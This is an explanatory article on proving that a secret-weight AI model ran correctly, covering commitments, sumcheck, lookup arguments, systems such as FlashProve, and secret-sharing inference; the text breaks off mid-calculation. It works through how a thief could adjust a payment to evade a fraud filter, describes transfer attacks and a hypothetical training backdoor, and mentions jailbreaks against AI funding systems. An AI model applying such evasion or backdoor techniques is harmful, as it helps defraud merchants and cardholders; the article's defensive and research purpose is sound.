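# Proving that an AI model with secret weights ran correctly and was soundly trained, and whether the secrecy protects it from adversarial inputs

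## Why people want to trust a model they cannot see

Verifiable machine learning, a field between cryptography and AI, aims to let the operator of an AI model give outsiders convincing evidence about what the model computed, or how the operator trained it, without revealing the model. People need this evidence because many of them now depend on models that run on someone else's computers. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between companies, which regard their trained models as valuable property and will not reveal them, and customers, who want assurance that an answer came from the promised model and not from a shortcut.

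In a January 2024 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described a dilemma for blockchain programs that would let an AI model make decisions, such as how to settle a dispute over money. If the model is closed, outsiders cannot check how it works and must trust whoever runs it. If it is open, an attacker can download it, optimise attacks against the copy for as long as it takes, and then use only the successful ones against the live system.

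As a way out, he suggested hiding the model and using cryptography to prove that it ran correctly and that its makers trained it reasonably. He raised two objections himself. The cryptography adds computational overhead, and attackers can often fool a model without seeing inside it. For the second objection, he quoted *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016). In that paper, the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, crafts inputs that fool the substitute, and sends them to the victim. With 800 queries to each, this attack made a classifier hosted by Amazon err on 96.19% of such inputs and one hosted by Google on 88.94%. These old results on simple tasks are limited evidence about current models, but they are enough to make the objection serious.

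Buterin still worries about attacks. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports his September 2025 comment that if an AI hands out project funding, people will put a jailbreak (text that gets a language model to ignore its instructions) plus "gimme all the money" wherever they can.

### A payment filter, with and without its weights

A fraud filter for card payments raises the same dilemma, and a small one can be worked through by hand, though real ones are large. The payment company Stripe's AI models use hundreds of risk factors to score each payment from 0 to 99, and by default Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more, according to its documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*. Merchants see the outcome and sometimes the score, but not the model.

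Suppose instead that a filter looks at three numbers: the amount in hundreds of euros (x₁), how many payments the card has made in the past day (x₂), and an index of how unusual the shop is for this cardholder (x₃). It computes

s(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 12

and blocks the payment if s(x) is zero or more. Write f(x) for the decision, block or approve. The numbers 2, 1, 2 and −12 are the model's weights, the numbers that fix what it computes. Training is the procedure that found them, by adjusting them until the decisions fitted a file of past payments with known outcomes. Inference is running the finished model on a new payment. The company that holds the weights and runs the model is the provider.

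A thief now tries to spend €400 on a stolen card that has been used for three payments that day, at a shop with an index of 2. The score is 8 + 3 + 4 − 12 = 3, and the filter blocks the payment. To decide what to change, the thief can use the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each input. For this filter the gradient is (2, 1, 2), the weights without the constant. In a deep neural network the gradient differs from one input to the next, but anyone who holds the weights can compute it mechanically.

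An adversarial input is an input altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the alteration as the smallest change d for which f(x + d) differs from f(x). For a linear filter like this one they give it in closed form:

d = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖²

where w is the gradient and ‖w‖² the sum of its squares, here 9. So d is −⅓ of (2, 1, 2), or about (−0.67, −0.33, −0.67). That brings the payment exactly to the boundary, and a slightly longer step (they use 2% more) carries it across. For a deep network they treat the model as linear around the current input, take this step, recompute the gradient and repeat. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, the changes they found averaged about 0.2% of the size of the image, and each took less than a second to compute.

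A thief cannot take back a third of a payment. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its guide to attacks on machine learning that methods built for images often produce infeasible inputs in fields where the data must obey rules. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the features of a card transaction into those the fraudster controls, such as the amount, those the fraudster knows but cannot control, and those the fraudster does not know, such as the card's payment history. If the thief above controls only the amount, the score must still fall by 3. Each €100 adds 2 to the score, so the thief must cut the amount by more than €150, and any amount under €250 goes through.

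That calculation took one division, but it needed the weights and the card's history. A thief without them has to guess amounts, and each guess is a real payment that may get the card blocked. Lunghi and colleagues stress that in fraud, testing an attack is the same as carrying it out. But a fraudster doesn't need the *smallest* change, only one that gets past the filter and leaves a profit. Researchers who work on images want alterations too faint for a person to notice, whereas human investigators of fraud look at only the few most suspicious payments.

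A published example shows how much the choice of features matters. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) lists part of one fraudulent transaction before and after an attack on a logistic regression model, which is closely related to the filter above. The time stamp moves from 48884.0 to 48886.2 and a feature labelled V1 from −2.14 to −4.34; V2 and V3 also drop by 2.2. The paper concludes that the attack targets abstract features and barely changes the plain ones. But every listed value changes by the same amount, and the change looks negligible for the time stamp only because 2.2 seconds is a short time. V1 to V3 are also statistical recodings of the original data, so a fraudster would still have to find a real purchase that produces those values. The example is therefore good evidence that such a model is fragile, but weak evidence that a thief could exploit it.

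### White-box and black-box attacks

The thief who divides 3 by 2 is carrying out a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Buterin's dilemma is about white-box attacks on open models, and his proposal would limit every attacker to black-box attacks.

Researchers have long asked how much effort that requires of the attacker. NIST traces the study of such attacks back to 1988 and cites the linear spam filters that researchers fooled in 2004 as early cases. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) extended this work to deep networks. It showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image, found by maximising the network's error, could make a network misclassify it. It also reported that the same change could fool a different network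 trained on different data. Researchers have therefore known since the start of this work on deep networks that an attack prepared on one model might work on another.

Security engineers have a maxim, "no security through obscurity", which means they should assume that an attacker will eventually get the design. Lunghi and colleagues accept the maxim in general but don't apply it to fraud filters. They argue that a skilled attacker might well steal the weights, but that such thefts would not scale to many attackers, and the weights change over time anyway. So they assume secret weights and design an attack that learns from approvals and refusals alone. The provider can also use other defences, such as limiting queries or requiring signed inputs. None of these comes with the kind of guarantee that cryptographers are used to. NIST points out that defences against adversarial inputs are mostly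 empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work, and new attacks may break them.

### Committing to a model and proving what it did

The cryptographic half of Buterin's proposal uses two tools. The first is a commitment, a short published value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider can make one by putting the weights and a long random number through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string and which nobody knows how to reverse, and then publishing the string. A commitment must be *binding*, so that the provider cannot later find different weights that match the same string, and *hiding*, so that nobody can learn the weights from the string. Hiding requires the random number, because without it anyone could guess the weights, hash the guess and compare the result with the published string. For a filter with four small weights, this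 would take very little time.

A commitment covers only one version of a model. Stripe's models keep learning from new payments, so a provider like Stripe would have to publish a new commitment with each update. Merchants could then at least see when the model had changed.

A zero-knowledge proof is a proof that a statement about secret data is true, which reveals nothing else about the data. Three properties define it:

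- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover succeeds only with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing beyond the fact that the statement is true.

For the payment filter, the provider is the prover and the merchant is the verifier. In the usual procedure, as Peng and colleagues describe it, someone first writes the computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications. A setup step then turns the circuit into a public proving key and a public verification key. The provider runs the model on the payment x, obtains the answer y, and uses the proving key and its secret weights θ to produce a proof. The merchant uses the verification key to check the proof against x and y. Checking usually takes far less computation than proving, so a small shop could do it.

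Peng and colleagues express the statement in its simplest form as f_θ(x) − y = 0, meaning that the provider knows some weights θ that turn the input x into the answer y. That alone is almost worthless, because a provider that wanted to refuse a particular customer could pick weights that do so and truthfully prove it. The full statement is that the provider knows weights that both match the published commitment and turn x into y, so every merchant gets answers from the same model.

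Two limits follow from the definitions. The zero-knowledge property covers the proof but not the answer, which the user sees and which carries some information about the weights. And because the circuit is public, outsiders generally learn the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and operations), though not its weights. NIST would call an attacker with that knowledge "gray-box". Such an attacker cannot compute the hidden model's gradient but can build a substitute with the same architecture.

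### Four goals that people run together

"Trusting" a hidden model can mean several things, and a technique that delivers one of them may do nothing for the others.

| Goal | Who wants it | Against what | Does the provider's proof of inference supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct execution | Merchants, cardholders | A provider that swaps in a cheaper model or makes up an answer | Yes |
| Sound training | Merchants, cardholders, regulators | Corrupted training data, hidden behaviour in the weights | No |
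| Secret weights | The provider | Rivals who would copy the model, fraudsters who would compute gradients | The proof leaks nothing, but the answers may |
| Secret user input | Merchants, cardholders | A provider that reads or keeps the data | No |

Requiring proof of correct execution can rule out legitimate changes to a model's output. For example, Stripe changes the reported risk score for a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform. If a merchant checked proofs, those scores would fail unless the statement being proved allowed for the change.

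Whether training was sound depends on what happened before the provider published any commitment. An employee could, for example, train the filter to approve every payment of exactly €313.13. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by inputs with a secret feature, and the provider could still truthfully prove that the model produced each of those approvals. Peng and colleagues therefore distinguish verifiable training, a proof that the weights came from a declared procedure on committed data, from verifiable inference. They place verifiable testing between the two, as a proof that the model reached a stated accuracy on a declared test set. Verifiable testing may be the most useful of the three for a merchant choosing between fraud filters, though a test set without €313.13 payments would not expose the backdoor.

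The provider wants secret weights to protect its investment and to defend against adversarial inputs. Secrecy may stop rivals from copying the model but still fail to stop a fraudster, who needs only some inputs that get through.

An ordinary zero-knowledge proof of inference protects the secrets of the prover, which is the provider, but not the user's input. This point causes the most confusion, because the name "zero-knowledge" suggests that nobody learns anything. In the workflow that Peng and colleagues draw, the client gives its input x to the provider. A merchant who uses such a service sends it card data in readable form and gets back an answer with a proof. Hiding the input from the provider requires another technique, such as homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The survey rates that technique as very high in computational overhead, with no verification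 of its own, and zero-knowledge proofs as moderate to high in overhead and strong in verification.

Buterin no longer relies on a single tool. According to ForkLog, his February 2026 list of ways to use AI without having to trust anyone included running language models on the user's own machine, protecting privacy with cryptography, and having the user's own software check both proofs and hardware-signed statements about which code a remote machine runs.

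Others favour one approach more strongly. Supporters of cryptographic proof would keep the weights secret and attach to each answer a proof that it came from the model the provider committed to. Supporters of encrypted computation object that the provider could still read the user's inputs, and want the model to run on encrypted inputs instead. Others think that sealed hardware, fingerprints of a model's behaviour and repeated runs can catch most cheating with far less computation. Some would publish the weights, immediately or after a delay, because they expect outside scrutiny to help more than secrecy, which attackers may be able to work around.

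## The case for proof: showing that a committed secret model gave an answer

A provider could run a smaller model than it promised, cut the input short or reuse an old answer, and the output might look much the same. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a proof system for language models, lists four kinds of evidence a provider could attach to an answer: a statement from trusted hardware, a repeat run by other parties, a statistical fingerprint of the computation, and a cryptographic proof. Solberg argues that only the proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone, and that anyone can check it at any later time without the weights.

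The case for proof is strongest when the model must stay secret. Fingerprints and repeat runs work when the checker holds the weights, but the customer of a secret model never does, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. Trusted hardware requires less of the customer but makes everyone depend on the chip maker's keys and firmware. A signed receipt is weak evidence because the signature comes from the party under suspicion. If a cardholder sued over a refused payment two years later, a merchant with a proof could give it to the court along with the payment details, the answer and the commitment. The court's expert could then check the proof on an ordinary computer without the provider's help.

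*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a research workshop, says participants paid considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, so that an auditor can tell whether it is the one outsiders tested. The report adds that developers would benefit too, because such proofs would reveal tampering by an insider. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions another use, compliance with "AI pacing requirements", meaning rules on how fast companies may develop AI.

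### The statement that the provider proves

Everything depends on what the proof is a proof *of*. Write C for the published commitment, A for the model's architecture, x for the input and y for the output. All four are public. The weights W are secret, and so is the random number r that the commitment function, Com, mixes in. The provider proves this relation:

there exist W and r such that Com(W, r) = C and A(W, x) = y.

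For the payment filter, W is (2, 1, 2, −12), x is (4, 3, 2) and y is "block".

Proving only that suitable weights exist would be too weak. Because the commitment is so short, a vast number of weight files match the same C, and for any given answer, some of them probably produce it, though nobody can find them. Cryptographers therefore design proof systems to have a stronger property, *knowledge soundness*, which means that a prover that convinces the verifier must hold suitable weights. They define this precisely using a hypothetical program, called an extractor, that could recover W from any prover that succeeds often enough.

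Language models usually pick each next token (a word or part of a word) at random from likely candidates, so the same weights and prompt can give many answers. Solberg therefore adds a seed that fixes these random choices and requires that the provider not choose it. Otherwise the provider could try seeds until it got an answer it liked, then prove that the model gave it.

The relation does not specify which machine ran the computation or when. Song describes such a statement as one about what the provider holds, whichever processor did the work. That is enough for most purposes, because a provider that skips the computation at first but produces it correctly later has saved nothing.

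### Turning the model into whole numbers

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. After every addition or multiplication, they divide by the prime and keep only the remainder. Modulo 97, the constant −12 becomes 85, so the score of the thief's payment is 8 + 3 + 4 + 85 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3, the same result as 8 + 3 + 4 − 12 in ordinary arithmetic.

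Models normally use floating-point numbers, which hold a limited number of digits and are rounded after each step, so the result can change with the order in which a processor adds them. Solberg notes that one changed token changes all the tokens after it. Most systems therefore prove the computation of an *integer version* of the model, which approximates it with whole numbers and loses some accuracy.

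Suppose the integer version stores numbers in hundredths. Then 0.37 × 0.52 becomes 37 × 52 = 1,924 ten-thousandths, which the model has to round to 19 hundredths. Rounding is awkward to write as additions and multiplications but easy to check. The provider supplies the result 19 and the remainder 24, and proves that 19 × 100 + 24 = 1,924 and that the remainder lies between −50 and 49. Much of a proof consists of such hints, which are hard to compute with field arithmetic but easy to check with it.

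Because the arithmetic uses remainders, a positive score that is too large can *wrap*, or turn negative. In a field of 97 elements, 0 to 48 can stand for themselves and 49 to 96 for the negatives from −48 to −1. A €3,000 payment with x₂ = x₃ = 1 has a true score of 60 + 1 + 2 − 12 = 51. Modulo 97, that is the same element as −46, so the filter would approve the payment, and the provider could produce a valid proof of the approval.

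Large primes make wrapping rarer but don't prevent it. Sable uses a prime of about 2³¹ because numbers of that size fit in a machine word, which makes the prover fast, but a single entry in a large matrix product can reach 2²⁹. Solberg therefore attaches a bound to every step and proves that an equation that holds in the field also holds for ordinary whole numbers within those bounds. In one test, a forged proof with a wrapped number failed, but the same forgery passed after Solberg removed one bound from the prover and the verifier.

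### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. The verifier can use Freivalds' algorithm to check a product without redoing the multiplication.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A cheating provider claims a matrix C that is the same except that the last entry is 51. The verifier picks a random vector, say v = (3, 5), and compares Cv with A(Bv):

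- Bv = (5·3 + 6·5, 7·3 + 8·5) = (45, 61)
- A(Bv) = (45 + 2·61, 3·45 + 4·61) = (167, 379)
- Cv = (19·3 + 22·5, 43·3 + 51·5) = (167, 384)

The second entries differ, so the verifier rejects. It would have missed the false entry only if the second number in v had been 0, which has a 1 in 97 chance if the verifier draws the numbers in v at random from the field of 97 elements. The same bound holds however many entries of C are wrong, because at least one row of C − AB is then nonzero, and a nonzero row multiplied by a random vector gives 0 with probability at most 1 divided by the size of the field.

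The check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the textbook way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. But the verifier needs B to compute Bv, and in a secret model B contains the weights.

### The sumcheck protocol on the payment filter

The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, gets around this. It reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one value at one random point. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, observe that each entry of a matrix product is exactly such a sum, and so is the score of the payment filter if the constant −12 counts as a weight on an input that is always 1. Label the four terms with two bits, a and b:

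| a, b | Weight | Input | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 1 | −12 | 1 | −12 |

The next step is to replace each column by a formula that gives the right values when a and b are bits and also has values elsewhere. The weights become w(a, b) = 2 − b − 13ab, and the inputs become x(a, b) = 4 − 2a − b. The provider claims that w·x, summed over the four rows, is 3. (The numbers below appear in full to make them easier to follow. In the protocol, both sides reduce them modulo 97.)

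**Round 1.** The provider sums over b, leaves a as a variable, and sends the resulting polynomial, g₁(a) = 11 − 45a + 26a². The merchant checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 11 − 8 = 3, which matches the claim. The merchant then picks a random number, here 3, and computes g₁(3) = 110. The provider now has to show that the sum over b at a = 3 is 110.

**Round 2.** With a fixed at 3, the provider sends g₂(b) = −4 + 78b + 40b². The merchant checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = −4 + 114 = 110, picks another random number, here 2, and computes g₂(2) = 312.

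**Final check.** The merchant needs to know whether w(3, 2) · x(3, 2) is 312. It computes x(3, 2) = −4 from its own payment. It needs only one number for the weights, w(3, 2) = −78. The product is 312, so the merchant accepts.

Suppose instead that the provider wants to let the thief's payment through and claims a score of −1. The honest g₁ adds up to 3, so the provider sends 11 − 49a + 26a², which adds up to −1. This polynomial differs from the honest one by 4a, so the two agree only at a = 0. The merchant picks a = 3 and gets 98, where the honest value is 110. The provider's next polynomial must now add up to 98. The honest g₂ does not, so the provider sends −4 + 66b + 40b². The merchant picks b = 2 and gets 288, but the last check gives 312, and the mismatch reveals the fraud.

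So a false claim forces the provider to make another in each round, until the last one is checked against a number that the provider cannot choose. The provider escapes detection only if one of the random numbers is a point where a false polynomial and the honest one agree. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the chance of escape over two rounds is at most 4 in 97. That would be far too high for a payment system, but Sable draws the random numbers for this part from a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements. A sum of 32,768 terms takes 15 rounds, which makes the chance of escape at most 30 in 2¹²⁴.

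For whole matrices, the verifier first reduces the entire product to one sum by picking random combinations of the rows and columns, much as in Freivalds's check. Solberg credits Justin Thaler with showing in 2013 how to prove matrix products this way with little extra work for the prover.

### Looking up what is not a sum

The filter still has to turn the score 3 into "block", and a neural network applies curved or kinked functions between its matrix products. Both take many additions and multiplications to express, so proof systems use a *lookup argument*, in which a public table lists every valid pair of input and output and the prover shows that each pair the model used appears there. For the filter, the table has 97 rows, which pair the scores from 0 to 48 with "block" and the negative scores with "approve".

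Many current systems use a method that Ulrich Haböck published in 2022 under the name LogUp. A random number first compresses each pair into a single field element. Call the elements that the model used f₁, f₂ and so on, call the elements in the table t₁, t₂ and so on, and let mⱼ be the number of times the model used row j. The verifier picks a random α, and the provider proves that

Σ 1/(α − fᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ).

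If every f is in the table, the two sides are the same sum with the terms grouped differently. If the provider includes the false pair (3, approve), the left side has a term with no match on the right, and the sides agree only for a few values of α. Both sides are long sums, so the provider can use the sumcheck protocol to prove their values.

The method can miss a false pair that is repeated as many times as the field has elements. In a field of 97 elements, for example, 97 copies of the same false pair add up to 97/(α − f), which is 0, so they drop out of the equation. Real models can need enough lookups for this to happen. One sequence of 16,384 tokens through the 32-billion-parameter model that Solberg tested needs about 700 billion lookups, several hundred times Sable's prime. Solberg splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰, each with its own count, so that no group can contain enough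 copies of a false pair to cancel out.

### Chaining the layers and opening the commitment

In the example, the merchant could compute x(3, 2) because x was its own payment. Inside a deep network, a layer's input is the previous layer's output, which the merchant never sees. So the provider states the value of x(3, 2) and proves it with another sumcheck over the previous layer. This repeats backwards through the network until the claim is about the user's input, which the merchant knows. The method is called GKR, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, who introduced it. With GKR, the provider doesn't have to commit to every intermediate result, although outputs that come from a table generally still need a commitment.

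Each layer also leaves a claim about its weights to be proved, such as w(3, 2) = −78. The provider proves such a claim by *opening* the commitment, which here means showing that the committed weights give −78 at the point (3, 2). With a plain hash of the weight file, the provider could not do this without revealing the file, so proof systems use a different kind of commitment.

One common construction first lengthens the weight file with an error-correcting code, like those that let scratched discs play. If the code doubles the length, any two different weight files differ in more than half of their encoded positions, so comparing them at 100 random positions would miss the difference with a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The provider then hashes the positions in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string remains. The hashes form a Merkle tree, and the last string is the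 commitment. The provider can later reveal a single position and prove that it belongs to the committed file. To open the commitment at (3, 2), the provider repeatedly folds the encoded file to half its length until almost nothing is left, and the verifier spot-checks the folds. A cheating provider might commit to a string that isn't a proper encoding, so the systems also test that the string is close to a proper encoding.

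Another family of commitments uses elliptic curves. Xia and colleagues describe each of these commitments as a weighted sum of millions of points on a curve. Such commitments can give very short proofs, but large quantum computers would break them, whereas those built from hash functions would probably survive.

### Removing the conversation

So far the merchant has had to answer every message with a random number. That is impractical for a payment service, and the exchange would convince only the merchant who chose the numbers, since an outsider might suspect that the two sides had agreed on them beforehand.

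Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed the standard remedy in 1986. The provider computes each random number itself by hashing all the messages so far. In the example, it would hash the commitment, the payment, the claimed score and the polynomial 11 − 45a + 26a², and use the result modulo 97 in place of the merchant's 3. If it changes the polynomial to suit the number, the number changes too. The whole exchange becomes one file, so a stranger can recompute the hashes and repeat the checks years later, which is the property that supporters of proofs value most.

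Hashing also gives a cheating provider more chances. In a live conversation, the provider has one attempt before the merchant notices. With hashing, it can vary a false message in private until the hash produces a number that lets the message pass, which would take an instant in a field of 97 elements. Designers therefore account for the number of attempts. Song's default setting keeps a cheating provider's chance of success at or below 2⁻⁴⁰, even with 2⁶⁴ evaluations of the hash over the life of the service. These calculations assume that the hash function's outputs are truly random, which does not hold for every protocol.

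### Where the hiding comes from

None of the steps above hides the weights. In fact, one run of the sumcheck protocol in the example reveals the whole filter. The merchant knows the payment, so the numbers in the messages give it equations for the four weights:

- 4w₁ + 3w₂ = 11
- 2w₃ + w₄ = −8
- 2(w₁ + w₂ − w₃ − w₄) = 26
- 4w₁ − 6w₃ = −4

The only solution is (2, 1, 2, −12). A large model would leak more slowly, because each proof reveals only a few numbers about billions of weights. But Solberg, whose system has no hiding, calculates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights, and so recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

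The usual remedy is to mask the polynomials. Before the protocol starts, the provider chooses a random polynomial, such as m(a, b) = 5 + 30a + 8a² + 17b + 60b², commits to it, and announces its sum over the four rows, which is 56 modulo 97. The merchant picks a random number, say 2, and the two run the sumcheck on w·x + 2m. The claimed sum is now 3 + 2·56, or 18 modulo 97. The first message changes from 11 − 45a + 26a² to 88 + 75a + 58a². The merchant can check that this message adds up to 18 but learns nothing about the weights from it, because any other weights with a score of 3 would have produced the same message with some other mask.

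The merchant's multiplier, 2, guards against a provider using the mask to hide a false score. Without it, a provider that wanted to claim a score of −1 could announce a sum for the mask that was wrong by 4 in the other direction, and the two errors would cancel. Because the provider has to announce the sum before it knows the multiplier, the errors cancel for only one multiplier out of 97.

Masking the messages still leaves w(3, 2) = −78 exposed, which is an equation about the weights, and the spot checks reveal positions of the encoded file. The commitment has to hide these too. Solberg describes the standard approach as adding random symbols to the committed data, so that the revealed positions look random, and adding a random "salt" to every entry before hashing it, so that nobody can test guesses against the hashes. Each technique is well known, according to Solberg, but combining them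 with a fast prover for large models requires its own analysis.

### From SafetyNets to FlashProve

Researchers combined these pieces over about a decade. In 2017, SafetyNets used sumchecks to let a client verify that a cloud company had run a small neural network correctly. It supported only plain arithmetic functions, such as squaring, and did not hide the weights, which the client already had. In 2021, zkCNN added zero knowledge and an efficient sumcheck for convolutions, the central operation in image classifiers. ZKML (2024) instead compiles many kinds of model into circuits for an existing general-purpose proof system and searches for an efficient layout, but proving these circuits takes a lot of computation for large language models.

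zkLLM, also from 2024, went back to sumchecks for the matrix products and reached models with 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). It added a lookup argument that suits the parallel hardware of graphics processors and a special protocol for attention, the step in which a language model weighs earlier tokens against each other. Attention needs the exponentials of a great many numbers, and a table with a row for every possible number would be enormous. zkLLM splits each number into digits and uses the fact that the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. For a six-digit number, two tables of 1,000 rows can then replace one of a million. It commits to the weights with elliptic curves, which keeps a proof under 200 kilobytes, as Xia and colleagues report. But the field elements are about 256 bits wide, and graphics processors are slow at arithmetic on such large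 numbers.

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the work of proving everything other than matrix products. A proof of a language model has to check rounding, ranges and table entries at nearly every step. zkGPT merges checks from neighbouring steps ("constraint fusion") and rearranges the circuit so that the prover can work on more of it in parallel ("circuit squeeze"). It proves a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on a CPU. Later systems prove a whole generated reply at once, so the provider does not have to prove the growing text again for each new token.

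Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026, with co-authors from institutions including EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare. It proves inference of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model with public weights. Like its predecessors, it uses an integer version of the model, with tables for the non-linear steps. By Solberg's account, it calculates in a 64-bit field, hides the weights and commits to them with an error-correcting code and a Merkle tree.

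FlashProve works in two phases, which Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, calls offline and online. Offline, the provider commits to the weights once, in about 39 minutes. Online, it produces a proof for each request. Three design choices make this feasible for so large a model:

- Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The prover does work for the roughly 17 billion parameters that a token uses and skips the rest.
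- The prover starts after the model has finished. All the tokens are known by then, so it can process them together, and many requests at a time.
- The weights stay in ordinary memory and pass through the graphics processor in pieces, so one processor is enough.

Proving still takes around 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model. A customer can check the proof, a file of roughly 19 megabytes, in about 20 seconds without a graphics processor.

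A FlashProve commitment can be used for only a limited number of batches. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127, which at 24 requests per batch matches Razzaq's figure of about 16 million requests. The limit probably exists because each proof reveals some positions of the encoded weights, and the random symbols can hide the weights only up to a certain number of revealed positions. Sable's commitment, which hides nothing, has no such limit.

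*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the result as a proof that one specific model generated one specific reply. Solberg, who built a competing system, gives a narrower description. Under the default policy, a proof covers a single token, the one most likely to follow a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each to be the most likely choice. A provider that wants to prove the full relation above for a long reply with randomly sampled tokens would need a different system, such as Sable, or further work on FlashProve.

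FlashProve does more to guard against errors than most earlier systems. It proves completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It also has two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean as a reference. Lean guarantees that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and Pogorelec reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to read the Lean statements and compare. Lean also guarantees nothing about the prover. This hardly affects soundness, since a bad proof from a faulty prover should fail the check, but it matters more for secrecy, because a faulty prover could put information about the weights into proofs that pass.

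### Hiding the architecture as well

In the relation above, the architecture A is public. Most systems reveal it because the verifier's work depends on the shape of the network. The merchant in the example took part in two rounds, so it knows that the score has at most four terms. In a real model, the verifier can infer the width of a layer from the number of rounds, and the number of layers from the chain of claims. A provider may well regard such facts as trade secrets, and they help an attacker build a substitute model.

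A provider can partly hide the model's shape by padding. If it adds four zero weights to the filter, the sumcheck takes three rounds and the score stays the same, but the prover has to work through the extra terms. Making the architecture part of the secret data hides more. The public program is then a general one that can run any model up to a certain size, so the verifier sees the same program whichever model is used. The relation becomes that there exist W, r *and A* such that Com(W, A, r) = C and A(W, x) = y.

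Recursion can help with this. A recursive system produces a proof, then a second proof that the verifier would accept the first. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies the idea to a version of the language model DeepSeek and gets proofs of constant size. The paper claims secrecy only for the parameters, not the architecture, but since the proof is equally long for every model, its length at least gives no clue to the architecture.

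FlashProve-Next (Song, November 2026), which is independent of Anthropic, aims to hide a model's number of layers, their width, whether it is a mixture of experts, and its number format. The provider commits to the weights and a full description of the model, and opens the description inside every proof, where only the proof system can use it. A public profile gives upper limits on size, and the addresses of all intermediate results depend only on this profile. Song also requires that a proof's length, its arrival time and any failure to produce it not depend on secrets, because a customer could otherwise learn something about the model, for example by timing the proofs.

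The system also checks only a random sample of the computation, 315 pieces by default, so a deeper model does not need a longer proof. With the default settings, the proof therefore guarantees only that less than half of the computation is faulty, whereas the relation above allows no faults.

Song has not yet reached the full goal. For models that don't use a mixture of experts, the public profile still reveals the rough dimensions, and hiding across different architectures is left to later work. The largest demonstration checked pieces of a model with 30 billion parameters, using public weights.

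## The case for encrypted computation: hiding the user's input as well as the weights

A proof like FlashProve's does not hide the user's input from the provider. Once the provider has a merchant's card data, or a hospital's question about a patient, it can keep the data, train on it or lose it to a thief, regardless of the contract. The merchant could avoid this by running the model itself, but the provider would then have to reveal the weights to the merchant.

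Private inference lets the user and the provider compute the answer together without the provider seeing the input or the user seeing the weights. The case for it is strongest where the law forbids the user to share the data, because no proof about the provider's computation would make sharing it legal. A provider that can't read an input, such as a payment, can't treat it differently because of its contents, but it also can't inspect queries for signs of an attack.

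Das, Azad and Saxena reviewed 62 systems for language models and related models in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026). They found that 49 aim to protect both the user's input and the model's weights. The user can usually still see the architecture, and the provider can see how long the input is.

### Multiplying two secret numbers

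Secret sharing splits a number into random pieces that reveal nothing separately. The first term of the payment filter multiplies the provider's weight of 2 by the merchant's amount of 4, again modulo 97. The provider picks 58 at random, sends it to the merchant and keeps 41, because 41 + 58 = 99, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 97. The merchant splits the amount in the same way, sending 31 to the provider and keeping 70.

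To add shared numbers, each side adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder because the product contains terms that combine one side's share with the other's, which neither side can compute alone. Donald Beaver solved this in 1991 with what is now called a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. The two sides hold shares of all three numbers without knowing any of them.

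| | Provider's share | Merchant's share | Value modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 41 | 58 | 2 |
| Amount x | 31 | 70 | 4 |
| a | 83 | 34 | 20 |
| b | 40 | 92 | 35 |
| c = ab | 61 | 57 | 21 |

Each side subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x, and announces the results. The provider announces 55 and 88, and the merchant 24 and 75. The sums are d = w − a = 79 and e = x − b = 66, which both sides now know. Since w = a + d and x = b + e,

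wx = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

Each side can work out its share of the right-hand side alone (the provider also adds d·e):

- Provider: 61 + 79·40 + 66·83 + 79·66, which is 42 modulo 97
- Merchant: 57 + 79·92 + 66·34, which is 63 modulo 97

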